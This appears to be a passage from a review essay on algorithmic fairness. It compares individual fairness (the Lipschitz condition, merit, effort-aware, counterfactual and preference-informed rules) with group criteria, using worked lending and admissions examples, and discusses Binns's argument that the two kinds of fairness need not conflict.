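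These distances also don't require the committee to prefer Bridget. The condition doesn't rank people, and the distances only keep each woman's chance within about 20 points of Alice's. The committee can also put Bridget and Claire 0.4 apart, on the grounds that they are good in very different ways.

The argument would be stronger if it compared pairs. A metric determines whether Bridget and Claire are more alike than, for example, two pianists with SAT scores of 1300 and 1400. Sensible judges might be unable to say which pair is more alike, and might still be unable to if the second pianist had scored 1390, which would make the pianists slightly more alike. No single set of numbers would then describe their judgements accurately.

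Fleisher concludes that current methods of individual fairness cannot be applied to such tasks at all. That goes too far, because a regulator can set a defensible limit without an exact measurement. It can use the smallest distance the judges would accept, as it can when arbiters differ slightly. The college then loses some freedom to distinguish between the two candidates.

Fleisher also considers replacing numbers with a partial ranking, which would order people by similarity only where possible. Fleisher fears this would require treating Bridget and both versions of Claire as tied, even though Claire's application has improved. But a truly partial ranking can leave Bridget unranked against Claire and still place the Claire with 1320 ahead of the Claire with 1300.

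The more serious weakness, which Fleisher also notes, is that a ranking doesn't record how large the differences are. It could require Claire's chance to be closer to Alice's after the second test than before. If Alice's chance is 0.9, the college could meet that requirement by raising Claire's from 0.10 to only 0.11.

Statistical parity needs only people's group membership, not a measure of how alike they are. Fleisher says this of group criteria in general, but equalised odds also requires a record of who truly succeeded. To make that record, a college that defines success by grades, graduation and service to the community has to combine values that may have no common measure.

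### Age limits and other sharp lines

Most people think a minimum driving age is fair, but it violates the Lipschitz condition. This casts doubt even on Eva's modest reading, on which every fair rule must satisfy the condition.

Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, reject the charge that the maxim is vacuous. They state it formally and derive from it both Aristotle's principle of proportionality and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's principle of integrity. They object instead that the maxim is too strong, because it determines the outcome of far more cases than anyone would want, and in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would find untenable. This is compatible with Westen's argument that the maxim determines nothing until someone defines likeness. If likeness is defined as distance, a chain of small steps can connect very different cases.

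*Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?* (Johnson, 2018), an earlier working paper, was harsher. Johnson concluded that, as a theoretical principle, the maxim is always either unhelpful or pernicious and gives no moral reason for any particular decision, but allowed that other values could justify using it in practice.

Randomised decisions can formally satisfy the requirement to treat similar people similarly. A state could give nobody under 16 a driving licence, give one to everybody over 18, and raise the chance steadily in between. Over 730 days, the chance would rise by about 0.14 percentage points a day, so people born a day apart would have almost equal chances. But among people applying on their 17th birthday, a draw would give half a licence and refuse the other half, so people of the same age would get opposite outcomes. A police officer could also no longer tell from a date of birth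 who may drive.

The state could instead make one draw for the whole country, using the shared threshold that Wu and colleagues studied. If the number drawn is 0.5, everyone whose chance is at least 0.5 gets a licence. That is everyone aged 17 or over, so the result is an ordinary age limit. It satisfies the condition because, before the draw, the chance of getting a licence rose gradually with age. If a legislature had chosen 17 after studying accident figures, the same law would have violated the condition, yet choosing the age at random hardly seems fairer.

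Lotteries make more sense when a cutoff exists only because places are scarce. If a college has one place left and two applicants with scores of 1300 and 1301, it has little reason to prefer the second, so giving them nearly equal chances is reasonable. Randomisation doesn't help when a cutoff is useful because everyone knows where it is.

A regulator could also write a jump into the metric at the 17th birthday. Law often stipulates which cases count as alike. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* points out that a system of precedent counts different cases as alike to serve other goals. An age limit instead counts nearly identical people as different, because a clear rule is easy to follow and enforce. But then the value of clear rules justifies the limit, and the metric merely records the result, much as Westen would have predicted. A lender could use the same argument to ask for a jump at a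 credit score of 600.

The lender's cutoff is harder to defend than the state's driving age. Everyone who lives long enough turns 17, so an age limit treats people alike over a lifetime, and someone born a day later waits only one more day. A borrower who scores 599 may stay below the cutoff for years and pay more for credit the whole time. Fleisher regards a clear violation of similar treatment as evidence of unfairness, to be weighed with other evidence. On that view, there is evidence against both rules, but the state can answer it more easily.

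The difference matters because, as Räz notes, a lender who applies a cutoff to scores may make decisions that violate the condition even when the scores satisfy it.

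## Equal treatment defined by merit, causes, preferences or base rates

A regulator who can't decide how similar two people are may want a rule that doesn't depend on that judgment. Researchers have proposed several rules that still aim for equal treatment but change the similarity metric or do without one. A single loan decision shows where these rules differ.

Suppose Ruth belongs to group A and earns $60,000 a year, while Nadia belongs to group B and earns $55,000. An applicant's percentage chance of repaying a loan equals her income in thousands of dollars, so Ruth's chance is 60% and Nadia's is 55%. Incomes range evenly from $40,000 to $80,000 in A and from $30,000 to $70,000 in B, so the base rates of repayment are 60% and 50%. The groups differ only because employers pay everyone in B $10,000 less than they would pay the same person in A. Without that pay gap, Nadia would earn $65,000.

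If the metric is the difference in chances of repaying, the two women are 0.05 apart. The Lipschitz condition then requires their chances of getting a loan to be within five percentage points of each other, but it allows either woman to have the higher chance.

### Never favouring the less qualified

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, proposed that a decision-maker may never favour a less qualified applicant over a more qualified one. Let f(x) be the benefit a bank can expect from choosing applicant x, here her chance of repaying, and let π(x) be the chance that the bank chooses her. Then, for any two applicants,

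π(x) > π(y) only if f(x) > f(y).

The bank may give Ruth a better chance than Nadia, but not the reverse. It may even accept Ruth for certain and refuse Nadia, so the rule permits the sharp cutoffs that the Lipschitz condition forbids. The rule doesn't require equal acceptance rates either. A bank may lend to group B less often than to group A, as long as it never passes over a member of B for someone in A who is no more likely to repay.

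The rule doesn't hurt a bank that knows everyone's chance of repaying, since it wants the best borrowers anyway, but Joseph and colleagues proved that it does hurt a bank that is still learning those chances. In their model, one applicant from each of several groups appears in each round, and the bank picks one and learns only whether that person repays. It may not favour an applicant until it has enough data to show that she is the better risk. Suppose the bank can place one group's repayment rate only between 60% and 75%, a second group's between 50% and 65%, and a third's between 40% and 55%. The first group is clearly better than the third, but the bank can't tell the first from the second, or the second from the third, so it must give all three equal chances.

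If members of the same group look identical to the bank, an ordinary learning method starts to do reasonably well after a number of rounds proportional to the number of groups. A fair method needs a number of rounds proportional to the cube of the number of groups, and no fair method can do better. Doubling the number of groups therefore doubles the rounds an ordinary method needs and multiplies the rounds a fair method needs by eight. If repayment depends on several conditions at once, such as a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default, a fair method may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of recorded traits.

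The delay does protect people. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) points out that the share of rounds in which ordinary methods are unfair shrinks over time, but the total number of applicants who lose out to someone less qualified can still be large.

A bigger objection is that measured merit can reflect past injustice. Nadia is less likely to repay only because employers underpay her, and the rule forbids the bank to make up for that. Joseph and colleagues do let the link between an application and its expected benefit vary by group, so a college can give SAT scores less weight in a wealthy population that hires tutors. That corrects a misleading measure of merit, but it doesn't help Nadia, whose chance of repaying really is lower. *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) considers candidates who have fewer skills because they had less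 financial support, and ranks each candidate within her own group. Nadia earns more than 62.5% of B and Ruth earns more than 50% of A, so Nadia comes first by this measure.

### Counting effort

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effort-aware Fairness*, start from a similar complaint. Two people can have identical CVs even though one of them had to work much harder for hers, and an ordinary metric puts them at distance zero. By analogy with Newton's law that force is mass times acceleration, they define

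effort = m × σ(a).

For income, a is the average yearly change over the last two years, in tens of thousands of dollars. The function σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for no change. The "inertia" m, which is at most 1, stands for disadvantages outside the person's control. They keep the Lipschitz condition but use the distance

d(x, y) = √(α(Eₓ − Eᵧ)² + (1 − α)(Sₓ − Sᵧ)²),

where E is effort, S is total income over four years on a scale from 0 to 1, and α is the weight on effort.

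Suppose Nadia's income rose by $5,000 a year to reach $55,000, while Ruth's stayed at $60,000, and that m is 1 for Nadia and 1/3 for Ruth. Nadia's effort is then 0.62 and Ruth's is 0.17. The distance between them is 0.09 on income alone and 0.33 when income and effort are weighted equally. Adding effort is an odd way to help Nadia, because it lets the bank treat her up to 33 points better than Ruth but also up to 33 points worse, and doesn't require it to reward her greater effort.

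Nguyen and colleagues tested whether effort matters to people by asking 149 US graduates to compare defendants' arrests or households' incomes over four years. Participants' overall judgements of difference correlated more strongly with differences in trend (0.71 for arrests and 0.79 for income) than with differences in totals (0.50 and 0.65). But participants did not see the disadvantages behind the trends. A rising income is also a reason to expect repayment, so their answers may reflect prediction as much as credit for effort.

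The inertia term is the weakest part. The researchers had no data on childhood poverty, so they used race as a proxy, which they admit is imperfect. They scaled each racial group's child poverty rate in 2012 so that m is 1 for Black people and 0.33 for white people. As a result, a white person's effort can never exceed 0.33, no matter how poor she was as a child or how fast she progresses. A Black person whose income falls by $6,000 a year scores 0.35, even if she grew up rich.

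### The same person in another group

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare Nadia with herself instead of with Ruth. A decision is fair to her if it would have been the same had she belonged to the other group. Let G be a person's group, X her other recorded traits, and Ŷ(g) the decision she would get if her group were g. Counterfactual fairness requires that, for every outcome y and every other group g′,

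Pr(Ŷ(g) = y | X = x, G = g) = Pr(Ŷ(g′) = y | X = x, G = g).

To check this, the bank needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how group membership and background factors U produce each trait. In the example, income equals U in group A and U minus $10,000 in group B. From Nadia's income and group, the bank infers that her U is $65,000. It then moves her to A in the model, works out that she would earn $65,000, and checks whether its decision changes. The bank fails this check if it sets each applicant's chance of a loan equal to her chance of repaying, because Nadia's chance of a loan would rise from 55% to 65%. It would pass if it first added $10,000 to every income in B, but Nadia would then have a 65% chance of a loan and Ruth a 60% chance, which the merit rule forbids.

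Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what group membership doesn't cause, but *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes the test as changing an applicant's race or sex while all other attributes remain constant. Nadia's income would then stay at $55,000, and the first bank would pass.

The definition in "Counterfactual Fairness" sometimes requires a decision-maker to use race. In one of the paper's examples, aggressive drivers tend to buy red cars, and so do members of one race, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that knows only the colour of the car will overcharge members of that race, while an insurer that also knows the driver's race can correct for this.

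The definition can also forbid acting on a correct prediction. If Nadia will default only because employers underpay her, a bank that foresees this and refuses her is counterfactually unfair. Hardt and colleagues thought a perfect prediction could hardly be discriminatory. Kusner and colleagues replied that the outcome itself can result from people being punished for things they can't control. But if the bank lends to Nadia, it loses money because of the employers' discrimination, and a loan she can't repay may do her little good.

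Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 US law students. They assumed that race and sex affect college grades, admission test scores and first-year law grades. They removed those effects from the college grades and test scores, then used what remained to predict first-year grades. The typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. Some of the extra error may come from no longer reproducing bias, because they tested the predictions against first-year grades that they considered biased.

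### Which other world?

No data can fully establish a causal model of this kind. In a simpler population, half of A earns $50,000 and half earns $70,000, while half of B earns $40,000 and half earns $60,000. On one model, belonging to B lowers everyone's income by $10,000. On another, it reverses the order of incomes, so that those who earn $60,000 in B would have earned $50,000 in A, and those who earn $40,000 would have earned $70,000. Both models fit the records exactly. They would even fit an experiment that assigned people to groups at random, because nobody appears in both groups. Adding $10,000 to incomes in B is counterfactually fair only under the first model.

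The second model is far-fetched, but it helps with a dispute over whether the definition adds anything to statistical parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that every counterfactually fair rule satisfies parity, and that any rule that satisfies parity needs only a trivial change to become counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replied that if a rule only satisfies parity, an adversary can pick a causal model that explains the data and makes the rule counterfactually unfair. The $10,000 correction is an example, since it satisfies parity under both models. Rosenblatt also recommends preserving the order of people within each group, which in effect assumes that something like the first model is right.

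People who agree on the data may still disagree about what it means to change someone's race. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that one must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes a world close to ours. If the only change were that Nadia's employer took her for a member of A, she might earn $65,000. If she had been born into A, with different schools and richer parents, she might earn $75,000. The bank's correction would be $10,000 in the first case and $20,000 in the second.

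Some critics deny that race can be a cause at all, since no experiment could change it. Kusner and colleagues answer that "race" is shorthand for many specific things, some of which an experimenter can change, such as the name on a job application. This is a good reply to that objection, but the bank must still decide which of those things to change. They also think that if race is protected, the mother's race should be protected too, which favours the larger correction. They suggest requiring approximate fairness under all the competing models when none can be tested.

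### Different treatment that people prefer

All these rules assume that everyone wants the same thing. Suppose the bank offers a short loan with high monthly payments and a long one with low payments. Ruth and most of A prefer the short loan, while Nadia and most of B prefer the long one. The Lipschitz condition keeps the two women's chances of each loan within five points, so the bank can't give each woman the loan she prefers. If A is the majority, the bank may give everyone the short loan. Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019) object in *Preference-Informed Fairness* that the condition then harms the minority it is supposed to protect.

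Their rule allows different treatment if the person prefers it. Write π(i) for person i's probabilities of each outcome. For every other person j, there must be some alternative p such that

D(p, π(j)) ≤ d(i, j), and i likes π(i) at least as much as p.

If Nadia gets the long loan and Ruth the short one, giving Nadia the short loan too would have satisfied the Lipschitz condition. She prefers the long loan, so she has no complaint. The same reasoning applies to Ruth. When there is only one loan and everybody wants it, the rule reduces to the Lipschitz condition, because anyone whose chance of getting it is too low would prefer any alternative the condition permits.

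An older idea, envy-freeness, requires that nobody prefer another person's outcome to her own. Kim and colleagues find it too strict, because a bank that gave a good borrower the most popular loan would have to offer it to every bad borrower who wanted it. Their rule permits such envy when the two borrowers are different enough.

They proved that respecting preferences can increase the benefit to individuals by a factor as large as the number of outcomes. Suppose a bank has ten kinds of loan, each the favourite of a tenth of its customers, and the metric puts all customers at distance zero. The Lipschitz condition then requires the bank to give everyone the same lottery over loans, so on average one customer in ten gets her favourite, while the new rule allows the bank to give every customer her favourite.

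The rule also lets a website show toy advertisements to a parent who prefers them while showing an equally qualified non-parent an advertisement for a well-paid technology job. This is harmless if the parent does prefer toys, but websites usually have to infer preferences from behaviour. An operator who wrongly inferred that mothers would rather see toys could defend steering them away from jobs as fair. Kim and colleagues warn that estimates of preferences may be less accurate for minorities, and that the available options may suit the majority. They also accept that some legal settings may require equal treatment even against people's wishes.

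### Average scores that follow base rates

Eva gives up comparing individuals. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, write this as

E_A(h) − μ_A = E_B(h) − μ_B,

where E_A(h) is the average score in group A and μ_A is its base rate. In the loan example, A's average score must be exactly ten percentage points higher than B's.

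Eva divides the requirement into two halves. The gap between the average scores may be no larger than the gap between the base rates, and it may be no smaller. The first half has the same form as the Lipschitz condition, D(A, B) ≤ d(A, B), with groups in place of people, D as the gap in average scores and d as the gap in base rates. The second half matches the inverse condition, which sets a minimum difference in treatment. Unlike distances, the gaps in the equation have a direction. If the two halves measured only the size of the gaps, a bank that gave A an average score of 50% and B an average of 60% would satisfy both, but the equation rules it out.

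The table compares the rules on four lending policies. The first sets each applicant's chance of a loan equal to her chance of repaying. The second does the same after adding $10,000 to every income in B. The third accepts everyone who earns at least $58,000, and the fourth gives everyone a 50% chance of a loan. For base rate tracking, the table uses each applicant's chance of a loan as her score.

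| | By income | By corrected income | Cutoff at $58,000 | Same chance for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's and Nadia's chances | 60%, 55% | 60%, 65% | 100%, 0% | 50%, 50% |
| Lipschitz condition | Fair | Unfair | Unfair | Fair |
| Preference-informed fairness | Fair | Unfair | Unfair | Fair |
| Merit rule | Fair | Unfair | Fair | Fair |
| Counterfactual fairness | Unfair | Fair | Unfair | Fair |
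| Base rate tracking | Fair | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |

The corrected policy satisfies the Lipschitz condition for Ruth and Nadia but not for everyone. For example, two people who earn $60,000, one in each group, are equally likely to repay, but their chances of being accepted are 60% and 70%. The cutoff accepts 55% of A and 30% of B, so the gap is 25 percentage points, while base rate tracking requires a gap of ten. Effort-aware fairness isn't in the table because its results depend on each person's income history.

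Base rate tracking does little to protect individuals. A bank can satisfy it by giving everyone in A a score of 60% and everyone in B a score of 50%. A member of B who earns $70,000 then scores lower than a member of A who earns $40,000. Like the merit rule, it takes the results of the employers' discrimination as given, and its second half forbids the bank from correcting for them.

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't violate the rule either. Eva also allows a ratio version, which does detect this. If the averages rise to 70% and 60%, they are still ten points apart, but their ratio is lower than the base rates' ratio. Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, compares the two versions by asking what each would require if it held for every possible way of dividing people into groups. Only a perfect predictor would pass the original. The ratio version would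 also pass a predictor that gives zero to everyone who will default and the same score, however low, to everyone who will repay, so a bank with a fixed cutoff could refuse every good borrower.

### Eva's comparison over the catalogue

Eva tests the first half of base rate tracking and the Lipschitz condition against the six discriminatory practices that Dwork and colleagues listed. The two criteria do about equally well on blatant discrimination, redundant encoding, redlining and cutting off business with a segment where the protected group is over-represented. These practices all worsen the group's scores. Base rate tracking exposes them if the group's base rate is close to everyone else's, and the Lipschitz condition does if the metric places the group's members close to other people. If past discrimination has made the base rates differ, neither criterion is sure to help. Eva suggests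 that a lender could then leave the predictions unchanged and give the disadvantaged group preference in its decisions.

Base rate tracking on its own can fail to detect the self-fulfilling prophecy and reverse tokenism. If a lender swaps the scores of a good payer and a bad payer in group B, the group's average stays the same. The Lipschitz condition would detect the swap, given a suitable metric. Eva replies that a swap helps one member of B as much as it hurts another, so it needn't be unfair to B as a group. Eva thereby concedes that the swap is unfair to the good payer in a way that base rate tracking doesn't detect.

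Eva also replies that a regulator can add group criteria, such as equal error rates or calibration, which will expose the practice when a lender swaps many scores. This reply is less convincing for reverse tokenism, because a single refusal barely changes any group statistic.

For the self-fulfilling prophecy the added criteria do help, but they leave base rate tracking with little to do. Let f⁺ be the average score of people who will default, and f⁻ the average amount by which the scores of people who will repay fall short of 1. If both are the same in every group, which is a form of equalised odds, then

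gap in average scores = gap in base rates × (1 − f⁺ − f⁻).

The last factor always lies between −1 and 1, so the gap in average scores can't be larger than the gap in base rates, and the first half of base rate tracking holds automatically. When base rates differ, the full equation holds only if the factor is exactly 1, which means the predictor makes no errors. Stewart and colleagues proved a general theorem that only a perfect predictor can satisfy both base rate tracking and equalised odds in this case, so a regulator who adds equalised odds usually can't enforce the second half of base rate tracking. Calibration implies base rate tracking, because a calibrated score's average in each group equals the group's base rate, so a regulator who adds calibration no longer needs base rate tracking as a separate requirement.

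## Whether individual and group fairness conflict

Suppose an employer uses a model to predict who would do a job well and interviews everyone who scores at least 70. Of 100 male and 100 female applicants, 40 men and 20 women get an interview. To equalise the interview rates, the employer raises the men's cutoff to 74 and lowers the women's to 66, and interviews 30 of each. A man who scored 72 loses his interview, while a woman with the same score keeps hers. Binns opens *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* with a case like this, in which the man complains and points to women with very similar qualifications.

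If the metric counts only the score, these two applicants are at distance zero, and the Lipschitz condition requires the employer to give them the same chance. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) generalises the problem. Its short proof, much like Xu and Strohmer's theorem, shows that the smallest correction that brings unequal groups to parity must give some people with identical original predictions new predictions that differ from one another.

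The review cites that theorem for its claim that the two kinds of fairness can't both hold except in trivial cases. The claim is too broad, because both proofs cover only the smallest correction. The bank in the earlier example, whose applicants had four different credit scores, satisfied both kinds. It gave everyone with the two lower scores the same chance and everyone with the two higher scores the same better chance, and it didn't need to know anyone's group.

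The choice of similarity metric also affects whether individual and group fairness conflict. Benítez-Peña and colleagues define similarity by people's non-sensitive features, so their metric leaves out any disadvantage that comes with group membership. They also describe the simple version of counterfactual fairness, which changes only a person's recorded group. Under that version, any correction by group is unfair by definition, even if it only undoes an error in the data. A measured trade-off is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how the researchers measured similarity.

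### A representation that serves both aims

Zemel, Pitassi and Dwork, three of the five people behind the 2012 proposal, soon tried to achieve both individual and group fairness with one learning method. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) replaces each person's data with a set of probabilities over "prototypes". A prototype is an invented person with a position vₖ among the real ones. Person x belongs to prototype k with a probability proportional to e^(−d(x, vₖ)), so nearer prototypes get more weight. If there are two prototypes, at distances of 1 and 2, the probabilities are 73% and 27%. Each prototype also has a score between 0 and 1. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the person's prediction is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.2, or about 0.71.

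The program chooses the prototypes' positions and scores to minimise

A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y.

L_z adds up the differences between the two groups' average probabilities of belonging to each prototype. L_x measures how much of people's original data the prototypes fail to reproduce, and L_y measures prediction errors. The designer sets their weights, A_z, A_x and A_y.

When L_z is zero, both groups are spread over the prototypes in the same proportions. If members of each group have an average probability of 60% of belonging to the first prototype, each group's average prediction is 0.62. Parity would still hold if a vendor gave the prototypes different scores, so an impartial body can build the representation and let vendors use it as they choose. The method also works for new people, unlike the linear programme of 2012.

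The method's support for individual fairness is weaker. People with similar data are at similar distances from every prototype, so they get similar probabilities, but the method doesn't limit how much those probabilities can differ. It can also weight each trait differently in the two groups, because good grades in economics might predict success at university in one community and sporting excellence in another. Two people from different groups can then get different predictions even if their data are identical. In the Adult income data, the weights for men and women differed most for having never married, which counted for more among women.

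Zemel and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 German bank customers, 45,222 people in the Adult data and 147,473 patients whose hospital stays they wanted to predict. The protected trait was sex in the Adult data and age in the other two. Their method did better overall than ordinary logistic regression and two earlier fairness methods at reducing the gap between groups while staying fairly accurate. On the Adult data, men's and women's probabilities of belonging to any one prototype differed by at most 0.27 percentage points. They then used a representation they had trained on income to predict people's age. Accuracy fell by less than 7%, and the gap between men and women shrank by over 97%.

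Their method also had the best individual fairness on all three datasets, but they measured this by comparing the prediction for each person with the predictions for her nearest neighbours in the recorded data. Suppose employers pay women a fifth less than men for the same work. A woman's neighbours will tend to include men who earn what she earns, rather than men who do her job. A model that treats her like those lower-paid men will look consistent by this measure.

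### Measured trade-offs

Benítez-Peña and colleagues list sixteen works that address both kinds of fairness. Nine of them add penalties to a model's training, which then minimises

prediction error + λ₁ × group unfairness + λ₂ × individual unfairness.

Raising λ₁ or λ₂ gives more weight to the corresponding kind of fairness. The reviewers found little guidance on how to choose the two values. They also found that researchers keep using the same few datasets. Adult and the German credit data each appear in nine of the sixteen works, and COMPAS appears in eight. Only nine of the works have public code, so the rest would be hard to check.

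Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, measured the trade-offs on those three datasets. They started with logistic regression and let information spread through a network so that connected people ended up with similar scores. One network connects each person to her nearest neighbours, to promote individual fairness. Another connects everyone in a group to an artificial member and then connects these artificial members to each other, to promote parity. They measured group unfairness by the gap in acceptance rates, and individual unfairness by the average gap between a person's prediction and the mean prediction for her five nearest neighbours.

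On the German data, reducing both kinds of unfairness by a third reduced accuracy by about 2%. On Adult, halving either one reduced accuracy by about 2%. The losses were much larger on COMPAS, where halving the gap in acceptance rates reduced accuracy by nearly a third and halving the gap from neighbours reduced it by about a tenth. In most of these cases, improving fairness reduced accuracy but did not require trading one kind of fairness for the other. This is partly because smoothing brings everybody's predictions closer together, which tends to shrink both gaps.

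The models that the researchers finally selected did less well. The table compares logistic regression with the nearest-neighbour network, in per cent.

| Data | Model | Accuracy | Gap in acceptance rates | Gap from neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Logistic regression | 79.3 | 26.3 | 34.9 |
| German credit | Nearest neighbours | 77.6 | 13.1 | 30.4 |
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 95.5 | 10.0 | 6.2 |
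| COMPAS | Nearest neighbours | 95.0 | 10.6 | 6.0 |
| Adult | Logistic regression | 80.5 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Adult | Nearest neighbours | 80.9 | 14.1 | 16.8 |

The network improved both kinds of fairness on the German data but more than doubled both gaps on Adult. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues recommend it as the best option in general, but the average changes they report across all three datasets are identical to those for the German data alone. The 95% accuracy on COMPAS is implausibly high for predicting whether someone will reoffend, so the data may have included information that revealed the outcome. In a separate simulation, the network designed for parity was the worst at achieving it.

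These results don't show that a given gain in one kind of fairness always brings the same loss in the other. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* describes a test on Adult in which pushing groups towards parity reduced individual fairness, but that test used a different method. The graph study also measured how alike people were by the straight-line distance between their recorded data. In its simulation, group membership was one of the recorded traits, so belonging to different groups made two people count as less alike. A metric that corrected for disadvantage might instead count them as more alike.

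### The same judgement as a metric or a target

Binns argues that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle. Consistency and egalitarianism, the view that people should in some sense be equal, can each support either kind of measure, even though individual fairness seems to express the first and group fairness the second. For example, if a biased test makes women's scores 8 points too low, an employer who uses a cutoff of 66 for women and 74 for men is treating like cases alike.

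Egalitarian aims can also shape a similarity metric. Luck egalitarians believe inequalities are unjust when they come from luck rather than from choices people are responsible for. Suppose two applicants get the same exam score, but one of them took the exam in her second language. A luck egalitarian could conclude that she is probably more able or worked harder, and set the metric so that she counts as similar to someone with a higher score. This corrects for her circumstances without using acceptance rates.

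In Binns's main example, a college decides that adversity lowers the SAT scores of applicants from group A by an average of 100 points. It can adjust the metric so that an applicant from A with 1500 counts as similar to one from B with 1600, or it can require equal admission rates. If the college instead believes that the gap reflects people's choices, it can leave the metric unchanged or require its predictions to be equally well calibrated in both groups. Binns pairs the measures as follows.

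| Judgement about the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| It comes from personal choices | Metric based on raw scores | Equal calibration |
| It comes from unjust structures | Metric adjusted by group | Statistical parity |

Measures in the same row share a motive but can lead to different decisions. Suppose scores range evenly from 1000 to 1400 in A and from 1150 to 1550 in B. If the college adds 100 points to A's scores to correct for adversity and admits everyone with at least 1450, it takes 25% of B and 12.5% of A. To reach parity without changing B's cutoff, it must add 150 points. It will then admit someone from A with 1320, whose score is worth 1420 after the 100-point correction, and refuse someone from B with 1440. The refused applicant can object even while accepting the college's account of adversity. The adjusted metric and parity agree here only if disadvantage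 explains the whole 150-point gap between the groups.

The other row has a similar problem. If a bank gives everyone a score equal to their group's base rate, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but they would violate individual fairness under a metric based on raw payment records.

Binns's lending example also combines two kinds of disadvantage. A bank finds that women have worse repayment records than men, partly because its clerks were more lenient about men's deadlines and partly because more women are single parents with unpredictable expenses. Correcting for the clerks' leniency makes the records more accurate, which helps the bank, but correcting for the expenses may mean lending to women who really are more likely to miss payments. Someone could support the first correction and think that the government, not the bank, should pay for the second.

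### Judging each person as a unique case

Binns rejects a possible defence of individual fairness, that a similarity metric treats people as individuals while a parity target treats them as members of a group. Treating people as individuals in the full sense means judging each case on its own facts instead of generalising from earlier ones, which legal philosophers call individual justice. Aristotle thought that general rules could not rightly settle some human matters. German lawyers call the idea *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case. The US Supreme Court appealed to something similar in *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), when it wrote of "respect based on the unique personality each of us possesses".

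Individual fairness doesn't satisfy this ideal either. Suppose two borrowers have the same income and debts and have each missed three payments, but one was in hospital at the time. If the bank's files don't record hospital stays, a metric built from those files puts the two at distance zero. The Lipschitz condition then requires the bank to give the borrower who was in hospital the same chance of a favourable decision as everyone else with the same file. Binns therefore regards individual fairness as a special case of group fairness, in which each group consists of people at distance zero from one another.

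This is a good answer to anyone who objects to all generalisation. It is less effective against someone who objects only to crude generalisations, because a lender can learn more about a borrower from five years of payments than from her sex. A regulator can also add hospital stays to the metric. Individual justice, by contrast, would rule out almost all automated decisions. Binns accepts this, and suggests that anyone who cares most about treating people as individuals should reconsider using machine learning for such decisions. A human reviewer could consider the hospital stay, though even a reviewer relies partly on experience with similar borrowers.

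### Two assumptions about what the data show

Whether a metric needs adjusting depends on how well the recorded data reflect what the decision-maker wants to know. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the traits a college would ideally judge (the construct space) from those it can record (the observed space). The college might care about grit, for example, but have only questionnaire answers. Since nobody can inspect the construct space, the college has to make an assumption about it.

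One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the recorded distance between any two applicants is very close to the true one. If the error is at most 0.01, and the differences between applicants' outcomes match the recorded distances to within 0.02, then those differences match the true distances to within 0.03. Under this assumption, decisions that are individually fair on the recorded data are also individually fair in reality.

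The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the Earthmover distance between the groups' true traits is close to zero. Any large gap in the records must then come from how the college or society produced them. This assumption supports a parity rule, because a college that gives both groups nearly the same distribution of outcomes has not moved either group relative to the other, which is what Friedler and colleagues mean by non-discrimination.

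A college that makes the wrong assumption about how accurately scores measure ability will treat people unfairly. Suppose recorded scores average 70 in one group and 60 in the other. If the groups are really equal, following the scores turns a 10-point measurement error into worse outcomes for the second group. If the scores are accurate, parity gives the first group worse outcomes than its ability warrants. If the true gap is 5 points, both approaches are wrong by 5 points, in opposite directions. A metric that added 5 points to the second group's scores would then be right, but the college would have to know the size of the error.

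Friedler and colleagues conclude that individual methods suit the first assumption, "what you see is what you get", and group methods suit the second, whereas Binns thinks that either kind of method can express either assumption. They disagree less than this suggests, because the individual methods in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* use recorded distances unchanged, while Binns lets the college correct them first. Friedler and colleagues class the 2012 proposal under the first assumption, reasoning that its metric would otherwise be unknowable. But Dwork and colleagues had explicitly considered adjusting the metric for disadvantage, so the classification fits only a version of their proposal that uses raw data.

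Evidence can sometimes help to choose between the assumptions. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT worked differently for African American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. But often the records are the only evidence available. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of a group whose members are more likely to be arrested for the same crime. Suppose 40% of each of two groups reoffend, and the police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 30% and 20%, just as they would if those were the true rates and the police caught every reoffender.

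### When people disagree about the causes

Binns's argument changes what the rejected man and the employer are arguing about, but doesn't resolve their disagreement. If the man thinks the women's lower scores are accurate, he will reject the adjusted metric for the same reason he rejects parity. Binns accepts that this disagreement is real, but says it is between views of the world, not between individual and group measures of fairness.

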